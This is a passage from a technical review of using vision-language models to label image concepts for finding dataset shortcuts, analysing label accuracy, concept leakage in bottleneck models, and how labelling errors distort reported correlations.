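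The CUB clean-up alone can't explain the gap. Both studies seem to have used the voted labels. Saralajew and colleagues found that these agree with the original per-image labels on about 82% of image-concept pairs, so an annotator who matched the original labels perfectly would disagree with the voted labels about 18% of the time. By the estimates above, LLaVA-1.5-13B disagreed with the voted labels between 35% and 71% of the time.

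The scoring method can't explain the gap between the two precision figures either. Debole and colleagues report "macro" precision and recall, which could mean an average over the attributes or an average over the yes and no answers. Averaging over both answers would raise LLaVA-1.5-13B's precision from 0.21 for yes answers to only about 0.61, even if all its no answers were correct. It would also change what the recall of 0.66 means. If LLaVA got nearly all the absent attributes right, it found only about a third of the attributes that were present.

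The remaining possible explanations are the prompt, the model, the images and the treatment of unclear answers, and neither study varied these one at a time. A simple test would add the species name to the prompt and keep everything else the same. Giving the model the wrong species name would be even more informative, because it would show whether the answers depend on the name or the photograph.

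Labels that score higher may not be more useful for finding shortcuts. A model that relies on the species name gives every photograph of a species the same label, so its labels can't identify the unusual photographs. Including the class in the prompt can also create a correlation between the class and the concept labels that doesn't exist in the images.

### How far to trust the other results

Grounding DINO's scores on CUB are surprisingly high, since the list includes attributes like "buff under-tail" that would be hard to draw a box around. The paper doesn't explain how the detector was prompted. If it had been prompted only with attributes of the species in each photograph, for example, false positives would have been almost impossible.

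Debole and colleagues obtained CLIP's figures by training a small classifier for each concept to turn CLIP's output into a yes or no, rather than applying a simple cut-off to its similarity scores. For Shapes3D, they also kept only the highest-scoring option in each set of alternatives. Someone without labelled examples probably couldn't reproduce these figures.

All three models did badly on Shapes3D, even though it looks like an easy dataset. Every picture has one floor colour, one wall colour, one object colour, one size and one shape, so five of the 42 attributes (12%) are present. LLaVA's precision of 0.13 is about what random answers would give. Since the models must be able to recognise colours and shapes, Debole and colleagues suggest that they did badly because the pictures look unlike the photographs they were trained on. The attribute names may also have made the task harder. The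 eight sizes run from "miniscule" to "enormous" and include "slightly big", which a person would also find hard to judge from a single picture.

The published table also gives identical margins of variation for precision and recall in all nine cases. This is very unlikely to happen by chance and suggests a mistake in preparing the table.

Debole and colleagues trained several concept bottleneck models on these labels and measured how well each predicted the concepts and the class. The concept figures below are AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5, and the class figures are F1.

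| Source of the concept labels | CUB concepts | CUB class | CelebA concepts | CelebA class | Shapes3D concepts | Shapes3D class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| LLaVA | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| CLIP similarity | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.96 |

A network trained on labels with a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.66 should rank images far better than chance, which is 0.5 on an ordinary AUROC, but the LLaVA-trained network scored 0.43 on CUB. Scores as low as 0.17 would mean that, for many concepts, a network tended to rank images without the concept above images with it. Either some of the labels were worse than the figures in the first table, or the score isn't an ordinary AUROC.

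The table still shows why good class predictions are poor evidence of good concept labels. On Shapes3D, the task was to spot a red pill shape. The network trained on CLIP similarities reached an F1 of 0.96, although its concept predictions were much worse than those of the network trained on human labels. On CUB, most of the networks started from an image model already trained to recognize the 200 species, so they could identify birds well even if the concept labels were poor.

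### Captions compared with autoencoder features

Choi and Lim compared two ways of labelling image attributes on six datasets with human labels. In the first, BLIP-2 or LLaVA-NeXT captioned each image, and a language model decided whether the caption implied the attribute. In the second, an image was labelled as having the attribute if a feature from ConceptScope's sparse autoencoder activated above a threshold. The figures are F1 scores averaged over the attributes in each dataset.

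| Dataset | Attributes | BLIP-2 captions | LLaVA-NeXT captions | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | Objects | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| DTD | Textures | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Waterbirds | Backgrounds | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| CelebA | Facial attributes | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| RAF-DB | Emotions | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Stanford40 | Actions | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Average | | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

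The autoencoder had a large advantage in this test. For each attribute, Choi and Lim used labelled training images to find the feature that predicted it best, then chose the threshold with the highest F1. They did no such fitting for the captions. The test therefore shows that CLIP's vectors contain the information and that a single feature can often extract it, but not how well the method labels a concept without labelled examples. A user without them would have to pick a feature by its GPT-4o name and guess the threshold.

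Many captions were too general. For example, a caption might mention a "pattern" where the human label was "dotted". LLaVA-NeXT outperformed the other methods only on actions, which a caption is likely to mention because they are often the point of the picture. All the methods did poorly on emotions and textures. Choi and Lim think that what CLIP represents limits the autoencoder on these concepts, and they suggest using models adapted to those kinds of image.

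Another test measured how strongly the features' activations correlated with CLIP's scores for the similarity between images and the attribute's name. The average correlation was 0.71. This is weak evidence of accuracy because the activations and the similarity scores both come from CLIP and could share its mistakes.

A label is more convincing if the model also locates the concept correctly. Choi and Lim compared the patches that activate each autoencoder feature with hand-drawn outlines for 150 categories in 2,000 photographs. They scored the match by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. The autoencoder scored 0.40, compared with 0.30 for LLaVA-NeXT's attention maps and 0.10 for BLIP-2's. The features located large regions such as lakes well but were less accurate for small objects, partly because the patches are coarse.

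### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

In the largest of these projects, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled people in a web dataset that developers have used to train image-text models and image generators. LAION-400M consists of links, some of which no longer work, but the team downloaded about 376 million images with their texts.

They first ran the YOLO11 detector, which drew 276,824,258 boxes around people. They used a fairly low confidence threshold of 0.25 because they preferred a few false boxes to missed people. They then dropped every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, since automatic gender labels did not reliably agree with human labels below that size. This left 199,931,986 boxes in about 108 million images.

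A person checked the boxes drawn around people in 200 images. Of these images, 82.5% had no errors, 10% had a box around something that wasn't a person, and 7.5% had at least one person without a box. The 82.5% figure has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Errors were counted per image rather than per box, so an image of a crowd with one missing box counts as a failure.

For perceived gender, Girrbach and colleagues had three multimodal models label three million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. They selected 100,000 boxes, nearly all with the same label from all three models, and used most of them to train a classifier based on SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP. They then labelled the full dataset with this classifier, which needs much less compute than the multimodal models. They did the same for perceived race or ethnicity, with seven categories and an "unclear"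 option, but first searched the images' texts for related words so that the rarer groups would have enough examples.

On boxes set aside for testing, the gender classifier was 97.2% accurate and the race and ethnicity classifier 87.4%. These tests are easier than the real task because they consist almost entirely of boxes on which the three models agreed. They also can't reveal mistakes that all three models make. On two other datasets with human labels, the gender classifier was 95% and 90% accurate, and the team suspects that errors in the human labels partly explain the lower figure.

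The best check used 648 images and two human annotators. For race and ethnicity, the classifier's average agreement with an annotator was 0.638 (Cohen's kappa), and the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.654. That difference is too small to mean much in a sample of this size, so the classifier agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. Neither level of agreement was very high. Many of these categories are hard to judge from appearance, and a better model wouldn't solve that.

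The classifier never confused male with female in this sample. It disagreed with people mostly over boxes that they considered unclear or mixed. It sometimes inferred a gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden.

The labels were accurate enough to reveal patterns across the whole dataset. For example, Girrbach and colleagues report that images of men and of people perceived as Black or Middle Eastern appear with crime-related text more often than expected. They also used the labels to measure how often each gender appears with particular categories in the text. These rates predicted 60% to 70% of the gender bias they measured in two models trained on LAION-400M, CLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion.

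This procedure's "unclear" option and its measure of agreement between people would both be useful in a search for shortcuts. The option keeps the labelling model from having to guess, and the agreement shows how much accuracy is possible. The tests of LLaVA on the 112 bird attributes included neither.

### What labelling costs

Asking a model one question at a time is slow. Kim and colleagues took 295 hours to label Waterbirds on two graphics cards, or about 0.42 seconds per question. Labelling their smaller datasets took the same time per question, so the total time depends almost entirely on the number of images times the number of concepts. At that rate, labelling the 1.28 million ImageNet training images for 428 concepts would take the same two cards more than seven years.

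Embeddings avoid most of this computation, because a model processes each image once and can then score it for any number of concepts. Choi and Lim's figures imply that training their autoencoder took roughly 22 hours on one GPU, excluding the time to compute the CLIP vectors. The trained autoencoder can score a new image for all 3,103 features at once.

Asking about several concepts at once also saves time. Wen and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 an image from a robot's camera and the task's full list of 11 to 21 concepts, such as "bread inside microwave" and "cup empty", and it returned a one or zero for each. They labelled only the first of every 50 frames and copied its labels to the other 49, so 9,000 frames took about 180 requests. Some of the copied labels will be wrong if the scene changed within those 50 frames.

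Their prompt also tries to prevent the kind of mistake LLaVA made with the birds by telling GPT-5.1 to be strict, use only what is clearly visible and answer zero if uncertain. This should reduce false positives but may cause the model to miss partly hidden concepts.

Wen and colleagues found that replacing GPT-5.1's concept labels with CLIP similarities made their system worse at choosing a robot's next action in all four tasks. This suggests that GPT-5.1's labels were more useful, but they didn't measure the labels' accuracy. They also warn that such labels may be unreliable for subtle visual states and complex spatial relations.

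GPT-5.1 is much newer than the versions of LLaVA in the bird tests and probably makes fewer mistakes. But error rates differ greatly between CUB, CelebA and Shapes3D, which suggests that the rate on one dataset is a poor guide to the rate on another. Checking a sample by hand is more reliable. A person can estimate the false-positive rate for a concept to within about 7 percentage points from 200 images that lack it, and the true-positive rate equally well from 200 that have it. Doing this for 428 concepts would take about 171,000 human labels, which would remove much of the benefit of automatic labelling. Doing it for only the 16 words that Kim and colleagues' pipeline flagged in MetaShift would take 6,400.

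## Can the labelling model bring in the shortcut it is meant to expose?

Deleting every background concept from a list doesn't guarantee that the remaining concept scores contain no information about the background. Kim and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds with the 112 CUB concepts, which describe only the bird. They computed each image's concept scores, then trained a second classifier, called a probe, to predict from those scores whether the background was land or water. If the scores describe only the bird, the probe's accuracy should be 50%, the same as chance.

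| Input to the probe | Accuracy on the background |
|---|---|
| Features of an ordinary ResNet-50 | 90.1% |
| Concept scores from CLIP | 72.8% |
| Concept scores from a CBM trained on human labels | 53.0% |

The CLIP scores come from a post-hoc CBM, a design that adds a concept layer to a network that someone has already trained. It projects CLIP's vector h(x) for the image onto CLIP's vector C for the concept's name:

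score = ⟨h(x), C⟩ / ‖C‖²

The score for "webbed feet" therefore comes from a vector that represents the whole picture, including any water.

Kim and colleagues suggest two explanations. CLIP learned from web images in which webbed feet probably usually appeared near water, so its vector for "webbed feet" may partly encode water. Alternatively, the continuous scores may leak small traces of the background, which the probe could combine across 112 scores.

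The experiment can't separate these explanations because the two CBMs differ in both respects. One uses CLIP and continuous scores, while the other uses human labels and, in Kim and colleagues' classification, yes-or-no concepts. It would help to run the probe on CLIP scores rounded to yes or no, or on continuous scores from a network trained on human labels. The training also differed, since the post-hoc CBM leaves CLIP unchanged while the other CBM's network learned the bird attributes from Waterbirds itself.

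The 53.0% also may not show that the CBM's concept scores leave out the background, because Kim and colleagues don't state which images the probe learned from. If it was trained on the Waterbirds training set, it could have learned to identify waterbirds from accurate concept scores and answer "water" for all of them, which is right for 95% of those images. On the balanced test images, the same rule would be right 50% of the time. The probe's low accuracy could then mean that the CBM describes birds well, even if its concept scores also contain the background. Training the probe on balanced images would rule this out.

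### Measuring leakage

Debole and colleagues measure leakage by comparing how much a model's concept scores and the true concept labels reveal about the class. Their procedure, for k concepts, is:

1. Sort the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the class, weakest first.
2. Take the first ℓ concepts. Train one linear classifier to predict the class from their true labels and another to predict it from the model's scores.
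3. Subtract the F1 of the first classifier from the F1 of the second to get gap(ℓ).
4. Repeat for every ℓ from 1 to k, then combine the gaps:

LEAK = (1 / kZ) × Σ max(gap(ℓ), 0)

Z is 1 minus the average F1 with the true labels, which makes the highest possible value 1.

The concepts at the start of the list have little to do with the class, so their true labels should predict it badly. If the model's scores for the same concepts predict the class well, the extra information must come from something else in the image.

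Suppose there are four concepts. The true labels give F1 scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 as the concepts are added, and the model's scores give 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The gaps are 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1, and the last counts as zero, so the average is 0.175. Z is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so LEAK is 0.175 / 0.5 = 0.35.

| Source of the concept labels or scores | Shapes3D | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
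| LLaVA | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| CLIP similarities, used directly | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| CLIP similarities, relearned by a network | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |

On Shapes3D, where the class is a red pill shape, both CLIP-based models leak heavily. The colours of the wall and floor are unrelated to the pill, but CLIP's scores for them seem to contain information about it. One would expect this if every score comes from a single vector for the whole picture.

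Human labels don't prevent leakage. The CBM trained on them scores 0.41 for leakage on CelebA, where the class is the person's gender, and Debole and colleagues trace most of this to the concepts "big lips" and "bald". This CBM passes probabilities to its final layer, which supports the idea that continuous scores can leak information regardless of who wrote the labels. Even with all 39 concepts included, every model's scores predicted gender better than the true labels did, so some of the information must come from outside the list.

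A simpler explanation for LLaVA's 0.99 on CelebA may be its prompt, which stated the person's gender before asking about each attribute. If LLaVA based its answers partly on the stated gender, its labels would correlate with gender, and a network trained on them would learn to include gender in many of its scores. Debole and colleagues don't make this connection. The model based on Grounding DINO leaks nearly as much, so the prompt is unlikely to be the only source of gender leakage.

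The low values on CUB mean little. After the majority vote, each species has a fixed pattern of concept labels, so a few dozen true labels probably identify most species, and the model's scores can do little better. A low value can also occur because the scores contain hardly any information. For example, Grounding DINO's value on Shapes3D is 0.06, but its F1 for the class is only 0.52.

LEAK also doesn't show where the extra information comes from. On Waterbirds, a high value could come from the water or from a detail of the beak that isn't on the list. Replacing the class with the background in the same procedure would measure the shortcut directly, but this requires background labels.

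### Good predictions from meaningless concepts

In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept vectors in a post-hoc CBM with random ones. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy approached that of the original network as they added more random vectors. CBMs with real concept lists of the same size did only slightly better.

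The reason is that enough random measurements of a vector can determine the whole vector. Suppose the network's image vectors vary in only m independent directions, so that each can be written as a = Uz, where z is a list of m numbers. A random matrix P with K rows turns this into K "concept" scores, c = PUz. If K is at least m, the original vector can be recovered exactly:

a = U(PU)†c

where † denotes the pseudoinverse, the matrix that solves this kind of equation. A final classifier trained on the scores can therefore learn to use anything in the original vector, including the background.

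The 112 CLIP scores in the Waterbirds probe are also projections of an image vector, so they would probably retain some information about the background whatever the concepts were called. Kim and colleagues didn't run the probe on 112 random directions. If those also gave about 73%, the result would not be evidence that CLIP associates webbed feet with water.

### Random and systematic label errors

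Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept layer faithful if its scores fit the true concept labels as well as possible on the images it will be used for. They then work out when a layer trained on a machine's labels can still be faithful. Let f be an image's vector, c the true label, c̃ the machine's label and ĉ the layer's prediction. Training on the machine's labels stops when

E[(ĉ − c̃) f] = 0

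where E is the average over images. The corresponding quantity for the true labels is

E[(ĉ − c) f] = E[(ĉ − c̃) f] + E[(c̃ − c) f]

The first term on the right is zero, which leaves only the second. So the layer is also the best fit to the true labels if the machine's errors, c̃ − c, are unrelated to the image's features. Schmalwasser and colleagues imagine a model whose errors are related to the features because it reports a boat whenever it detects water. A layer trained on its labels would learn to label water as "boat".

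The test used Elements, a set of computer-generated shapes such as a red striped square. It has 36 classes, so random guessing would be right about 3% of the time. The last column shows results with the trained final classifier replaced by the correct rule for turning concepts into classes.

| Labels used to train the concepts | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained classifier | Class accuracy, correct rule |
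|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% flipped at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Flipping a quarter of the labels at random did almost no harm. Random flips don't strictly meet the condition above, because they always lower the label of a concept that is present and raise the label of one that is absent. But the correct label is still the more common one for every kind of image, so the network can learn it. CLIP's errors don't average out in this way. The difference doesn't show in the trained classifier, which is nearly perfect in every row.

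Grounding DINO's result was only 4%, despite its concept accuracy of 85%. It often missed concepts that were present, but its concept accuracy stayed high because each picture has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so "no" is usually the right answer. The rule for the class needs all three attributes at once, so it fails if the model misses any of them.

Schmalwasser and colleagues also propose ranking labelling models by how strongly their errors correlate with the network's features. Grounding DINO ranks best, with an average of 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. But the differences are small, and Grounding DINO did worst with the correct rule. The measure seems more useful for detecting systematic errors than for choosing between models that make them.

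On CUB, all three models' errors also correlated significantly with image features for the 50 concepts tested. So systematic errors aren't limited to artificial shapes that these models rarely saw in training. This doesn't show that the background causes the errors, because the image features could also reflect plumage or posture.

Training the concepts on a different set of pictures can cause a similar failure, even if the labels are correct. When Schmalwasser and colleagues used abstract patterns to teach the Elements concepts, concept accuracy was 98% on the patterns but 77% on the Elements shapes, and class accuracy with the correct rule fell to 21%. They could predict such drops without concept labels for the new images by training a classifier to tell the two sets of pictures apart. If its error rate is ε, the estimated difference between the sets is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier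 can only guess and 2 when it is always right. On Elements, this estimate had a correlation of over 0.9 with the actual loss of accuracy.

Concept scores can leak extra information to the final classifier even when the concepts are predicted correctly. With correct labels, the concept layer made no errors on Elements, but a separate measure showed that the classifier still used extra information in the scores. Better labels would reduce mistakes like the boat-and-water one, but wouldn't necessarily stop leakage.

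### Do larger models avoid the problem?

Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 image-text models similar to CLIP, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. The models classified images by comparing them with short descriptions, without further training.

One test was the blond-hair task on CelebA. It also tests concept labelling, because it measures whether a model can recognize blond hair on men as well as on women. The other test was UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures that each show a city car or a country car. The two possible shortcuts are the background, which is urban or rural, and an object next to the car, such as a traffic light or a cow.

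The table shows rank correlations, which are 1 if two measures put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. For CelebA and UrbanCars, the performance measure is worst-group accuracy.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were better at ordinary recognition but hardly any better on the worst group in UrbanCars. The correlation between model size and performance was highest, at 0.52, on images where the surroundings matched the car, and fell to 0.16 where both the background and the co-occurring object were misleading. Larger models may be better at using context, which helps only when the context matches the car.

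The 0.05 depends partly on the prompts. With a different set of descriptions, the UrbanCars correlation was 0.19, so the relationship is probably weak rather than absent.

Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. On average, the larger model did 2.6 percentage points better on ImageNet and 4.2 points worse on UrbanCars. The UrbanCars loss came from the SigLIP and SigLIP2 models, where the larger one did about 15 points worse on average. Across the other 17 comparisons, the larger model did about 1.5 points better. In one SigLIP2 series, worst-group accuracy fell from 82.4% to 34.4% and then rose to 50.4% as the models grew. Because the results vary this much, size is a poor basis for choosing a labelling model.

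ImageNet accuracy isn't a good basis either. Three models that scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars.

The amount and quality of training data were better guides. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered dataset, averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered web crawl of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to filtering, but these averages don't control for model design. Their comparisons that do control for it still tend to favour larger and better-filtered datasets.

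None of the 194 is a multimodal language model, so the results may not carry over to LLaVA or its successors.

### Background errors in yes-or-no answers

Kim and colleagues chose yes-or-no labels from LLaVA partly to avoid the biases they had found in CLIP's scores. But LLaVA also seems to depend heavily on the background. When they asked it directly whether each bird was a waterbird or a landbird, it correctly classified only 4% of the landbirds on water. Its average accuracy was 74.2%. If they weighted this average by each group's share of the training set, as they did for their other Waterbirds results, LLaVA must have correctly classified at least 70% of the landbirds on land.

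Questions about single attributes may be less affected, but small effects can add up. Suppose LLaVA answers yes to each of 112 questions for 50% of birds on land and 55% of birds on water, and that its answers are otherwise independent. One answer would be almost no help in guessing the background, but counting the yes answers would identify it about 70% of the time, close to the probe's result with CLIP scores. Kim and colleagues could have tested this by running the probe on a CBM trained on LLaVA's labels, but they didn't.

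Looking through a random selection of images and answers revealed background errors, such as LLaVA calling an opener wooden when it was lying on a wooden table. The pipeline had removed "a table" from the ImageNet-Opener concept list but kept "wood material", so the table could still influence the classifier through that concept.

The proposed fix is an optional chain of models that removes the background. BLIP-2 names the main object, Grounding DINO and SAM separate it from the background, and LLaVA then answers the question again. GPT-3, which is given worked examples, runs this chain when the phrase "ignore the background" is added to the question.

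Kim and colleagues applied the chain to two concepts. The table shows how often LLaVA answered yes.

| Concept | Class | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood material | Can opener | 21% | 3% |
| Wood material | Letter opener | 41% | 11% |
| Knife-like shape | Can opener | 90% | 86% |
| Knife-like shape | Letter opener | 98.5% | 98.0% |

The answers about shape hardly changed, so the chain doesn't simply make LLaVA answer "no" more often. This small change also means that LLaVA's apparent mistakes about knife-like can openers have little to do with the background.

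It is less clear how many of the lost "wood" answers were wrong. Kim and colleagues had no reference labels for this concept and judged the new figures by common knowledge. Few can openers are wooden, so 3% is plausible. But many letter openers have wooden handles. If 20% of those in the dataset contained wood, LLaVA would now miss the wood in at least 9% of all the letter openers. This could happen, for example, if SAM cut out only the metal blade or BLIP-2 named the table as the main object. Checking a hundred letter openers by hand would give a rough answer.

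The repair also reduced the difference between the classes from 20 percentage points to 8, so it could change whether "wood" looks like a useful concept for telling them apart.

Someone still has to notice which concepts need repairing, and Kim and colleagues repaired only two of the 42 in this dataset. A more systematic check would be to paste the same object onto two backgrounds and ask LLaVA every question about both pictures. Any consistent difference in the answers would have to come from the background, and finding it wouldn't require reference labels.

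## How do labelling errors distort the correlations a pipeline reports?

Labelling mistakes can weaken a real correlation, hide it, or create one that isn't in the images. Which of these happens depends mainly on whether the labelling model makes mistakes equally often in the classes the pipeline compares.

### Equal error rates shrink a difference

Let π be the true share of a class's images that have a concept. The labelling model marks a share a of the images with the concept (its true-positive rate) and a share b of those without it (its false-positive rate). So the share of the class that it marks is

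f = aπ + b(1 − π) = b + (a − b)π

Suppose a and b are the same in two classes, whose true shares are π₁ and π₀. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

f₁ − f₀ = (a − b)(π₁ − π₀)

For example, suppose that 50% of the dogs in a dataset are near a bench but only 20% of the cats are. A model with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 will label 50% of the dogs and 26% of the cats as near a bench. The true difference is 30 percentage points and the observed difference is 24, or 0.8 times as large.

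Parent and colleagues derive this equation for SPELUNKA, which compares a captioner's labels for the top-ranked images with its labels for the whole set. The rates can vary from one entity to another. As long as a is greater than b, the observed difference has the same sign as the true one, so a captioner can miss many instances of an entity that is more common in the top-ranked images without making it look less common there.

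The result guarantees only that the sign of the difference is correct. An entity with a true difference of 20 points and a factor of 0.4 will rank below one with a true difference of 10 points and a factor of 0.9. SPELUNKA's usual minimum of 5 points can also exclude a true difference of 10 points if the factor is below 0.5.

The equation describes the average over the captioner's random mistakes, and a single run can deviate from it. An appendix to the SPELUNKA paper limits this deviation. With k top-ranked images out of n, the observed difference is within

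ε = √(½ (1/k + 1/n) ln(4/δ))

of (a − b) times the true difference, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. Parent and colleagues used at most 2,000 images per query. If 100 of them counted as top-ranked, ε would be about 15 percentage points at 95% confidence. In the FairFace search for "person", only the differences for "Asian woman" (18.7) and "Asian man" (16.9) are larger than that. The bound is cautious, so many smaller differences probably have the right sign too, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

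The factor a − b can be very small. When Kim and colleagues compared LLaVA-1.5-13B's answers with the bird attributes in CUB, its average recall was 0.92 and its average precision 0.21. Recall is the same as a, and b follows from the precision P and the share of images with the concept:

b = aπ(1 − P) / (P(1 − π))

| Images with the concept | False-positive rate b | Factor a − b | A true 10-point difference appears as |
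|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.18 | 0.74 | 7.4 points |
| 10% | 0.38 | 0.54 | 5.4 points |
| 15% | 0.61 | 0.31 | 3.1 points |
| 20% | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.5 points |

At 21% the factor is zero, because random labels would then also have a precision of 0.21. Individual attributes could have quite different rates, but with averages like these, some real differences between the classes would probably almost disappear from the labels.

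### The effect on a correlation coefficient

The phi coefficient divides the difference in frequency by the standard deviation of the labels, and mistakes change both. If p = b + (a − b)π is the share of all the images that the model marks, then

observed phi = true phi × (a − b) × √(π(1 − π) / (p(1 − p)))

The Waterbirds training set gives an idea of the size of this effect. The correlation coefficient between the class and the background, calculated from the group counts, is about 0.87. Kim and colleagues report 0.46 for the caption word "water". Part of the gap comes from the choice of words, because the caption word and the background are different variables. A caption can mention an ocean or a beach without using that word, and a picture with a land background can still contain a puddle.

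If the whole gap came from captions that omitted water, with no false mentions, the formula would give a value of about 0.35 for a. But the coefficient would also be 0.46 if captions mentioned water in 70% of the pictures with a water background and 15% of the others. We therefore can't tell from the coefficient alone whether the captions only omit things or also mention things that aren't there.

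Labelling errors reduce the coefficient from 0.87 to 0.46, which is 0.53 times its true value. Another feature that is about as common and as poorly captioned would therefore need a true coefficient of at least 0.38 to reach the 0.2 threshold that Kim and colleagues use for their published list.

### Unequal error rates create correlations

The equation fails if a or b differs between the classes. Suppose that 10% of the images in each of two classes have a concept, so there is no correlation at all. The model finds 90% of the real examples in both classes, but its false-positive rate is 0.30 in class A and 0.05 in class B. It marks

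- class A: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.30 × 0.9 = 36%
- class B: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 13.5%

With classes of equal size, the phi coefficient is 0.26, which would pass a threshold of 0.2, even though the correlation comes entirely from the labelling model's errors. A significance test wouldn't reveal this, because the labels really do differ between the classes. With 1,000 images in each class, the difference is about twelve standard errors from zero, and more images would only make it look more certain.

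Errors like these can also reverse a real correlation. If 20% of class A and 10% of class B had the concept, and the model had a true-positive rate of 0.90 in both classes but false-positive rates of 0.05 in A and 0.30 in B, it would mark the concept as present in 22% of A and 36% of B. A true difference of +10 points would appear as −14, even though the model is better than chance in both classes.

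A general formula separates the real difference from the false one. If bars denote averages over the two classes,

f₁ − f₀ = (ā − b̄)(π₁ − π₀) + π̄(a₁ − a₀) + (1 − π̄)(b₁ − b₀)

The first term is the shrunken true difference, and the other two come from differential error. For a concept in 10% of the images, a one-point difference in false-positive rates adds 0.9 points to the observed difference, while a one-point difference in true-positive rates adds 0.1. False positives are therefore the main thing to check for rare concepts.

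### Why the rates are likely to differ

Image-text models learn from web images in which some things usually appear together, so they may wrongly label one as present when they detect the other. In a dataset with a shortcut, the surroundings that trigger these mistakes often differ between classes.

Suppose a model wrongly reports webbed feet in 40% of pictures with water and 10% of pictures without it, regardless of the bird. In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds are on water, so the false-positive rate would be 38.5% for waterbirds and 11.5% for landbirds. On the balanced test set, it would be 25% for both. The gap between the two rates grows as the correlation between bird type and background gets stronger.

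LLaVA tends to label openers as wooden when they lie on wooden tables. This would have the same effect if one kind of opener were photographed on such tables more often. Including the class name in the prompt can also cause differential error.

### What a second model adds

One common safeguard is to accept a label only if two models agree. If each has a false-positive rate of 0.3 and their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly answer yes for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the images without the concept. If they make the same mistakes, the rate stays at 30%. For mistakes with a correlation of ρ, it is

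b² + ρb(1 − b)

which gives 19.5% when ρ is 0.5.

Requiring two models to agree also loses some true positives. If each model independently finds 90% of the real examples, only 81% will be found by both. Requiring agreement is still worthwhile here, because it raises a − b from 0.60 to 0.72. For models with a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, it would lower a − b from 0.50 to 0.35.

Requiring two models to agree doesn't remove differential error, even if their mistakes are independent. In the example with no true correlation, it would reduce the marked shares to 16.2% and 8.3%, shrinking the false difference from 22.5 points to about 8.

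There is good evidence that models' mistakes are far from independent, though most of it comes from text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice answers from 71 language models on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choices. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Sharing a developer raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points on this leaderboard and 7 on a larger one, so choosing models from different companies would probably help only a little.

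These figures can't be converted directly into ρ. Two models that both get a yes-or-no question wrong must give the same answer, so the relevant measure for concept labels is how often they fail on the same images.

In two tests, voting among models gave little or no improvement over the best single model. *Hidden Clones* (2026) combined 17 vision-language models on VQAv2, a set of questions about images. Weighted voting was right 86.70% of the time, compared with 86.29% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 95.06% of the questions. Five of the 17 models belonged to one family, Qwen2.5-VL, and their shared mistakes sometimes outvoted a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Weaker models in the vote may explain part of the gap.

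*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) includes examples where three independently trained vision-language models gave the same confident wrong answer while making little use of the image. Agreement between models can therefore come from shared priors about what a picture shows. The paper selected these examples, so they don't measure how common the problem is.

### Two runs of the same model

In *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) which concepts from a short list appeared in each text, such as "food" in a restaurant review or "music" in a film review. They asked twice, at a setting that lets the answers vary, and kept only the texts and labels on which both answers agreed.

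This removes answers that change from run to run. Mistakes that GPT-3.5 makes consistently will remain, because both runs use the same model.

Dropping the reviews that the two runs label differently can also change the frequencies. Suppose 10% of positive reviews and 10% of negative reviews mention service, but the negative reviews mention it indirectly and the two runs disagree about half of these mentions. After the disputed reviews are removed, service is mentioned in 10% of the remaining positive reviews and about 5% of the remaining negative ones.

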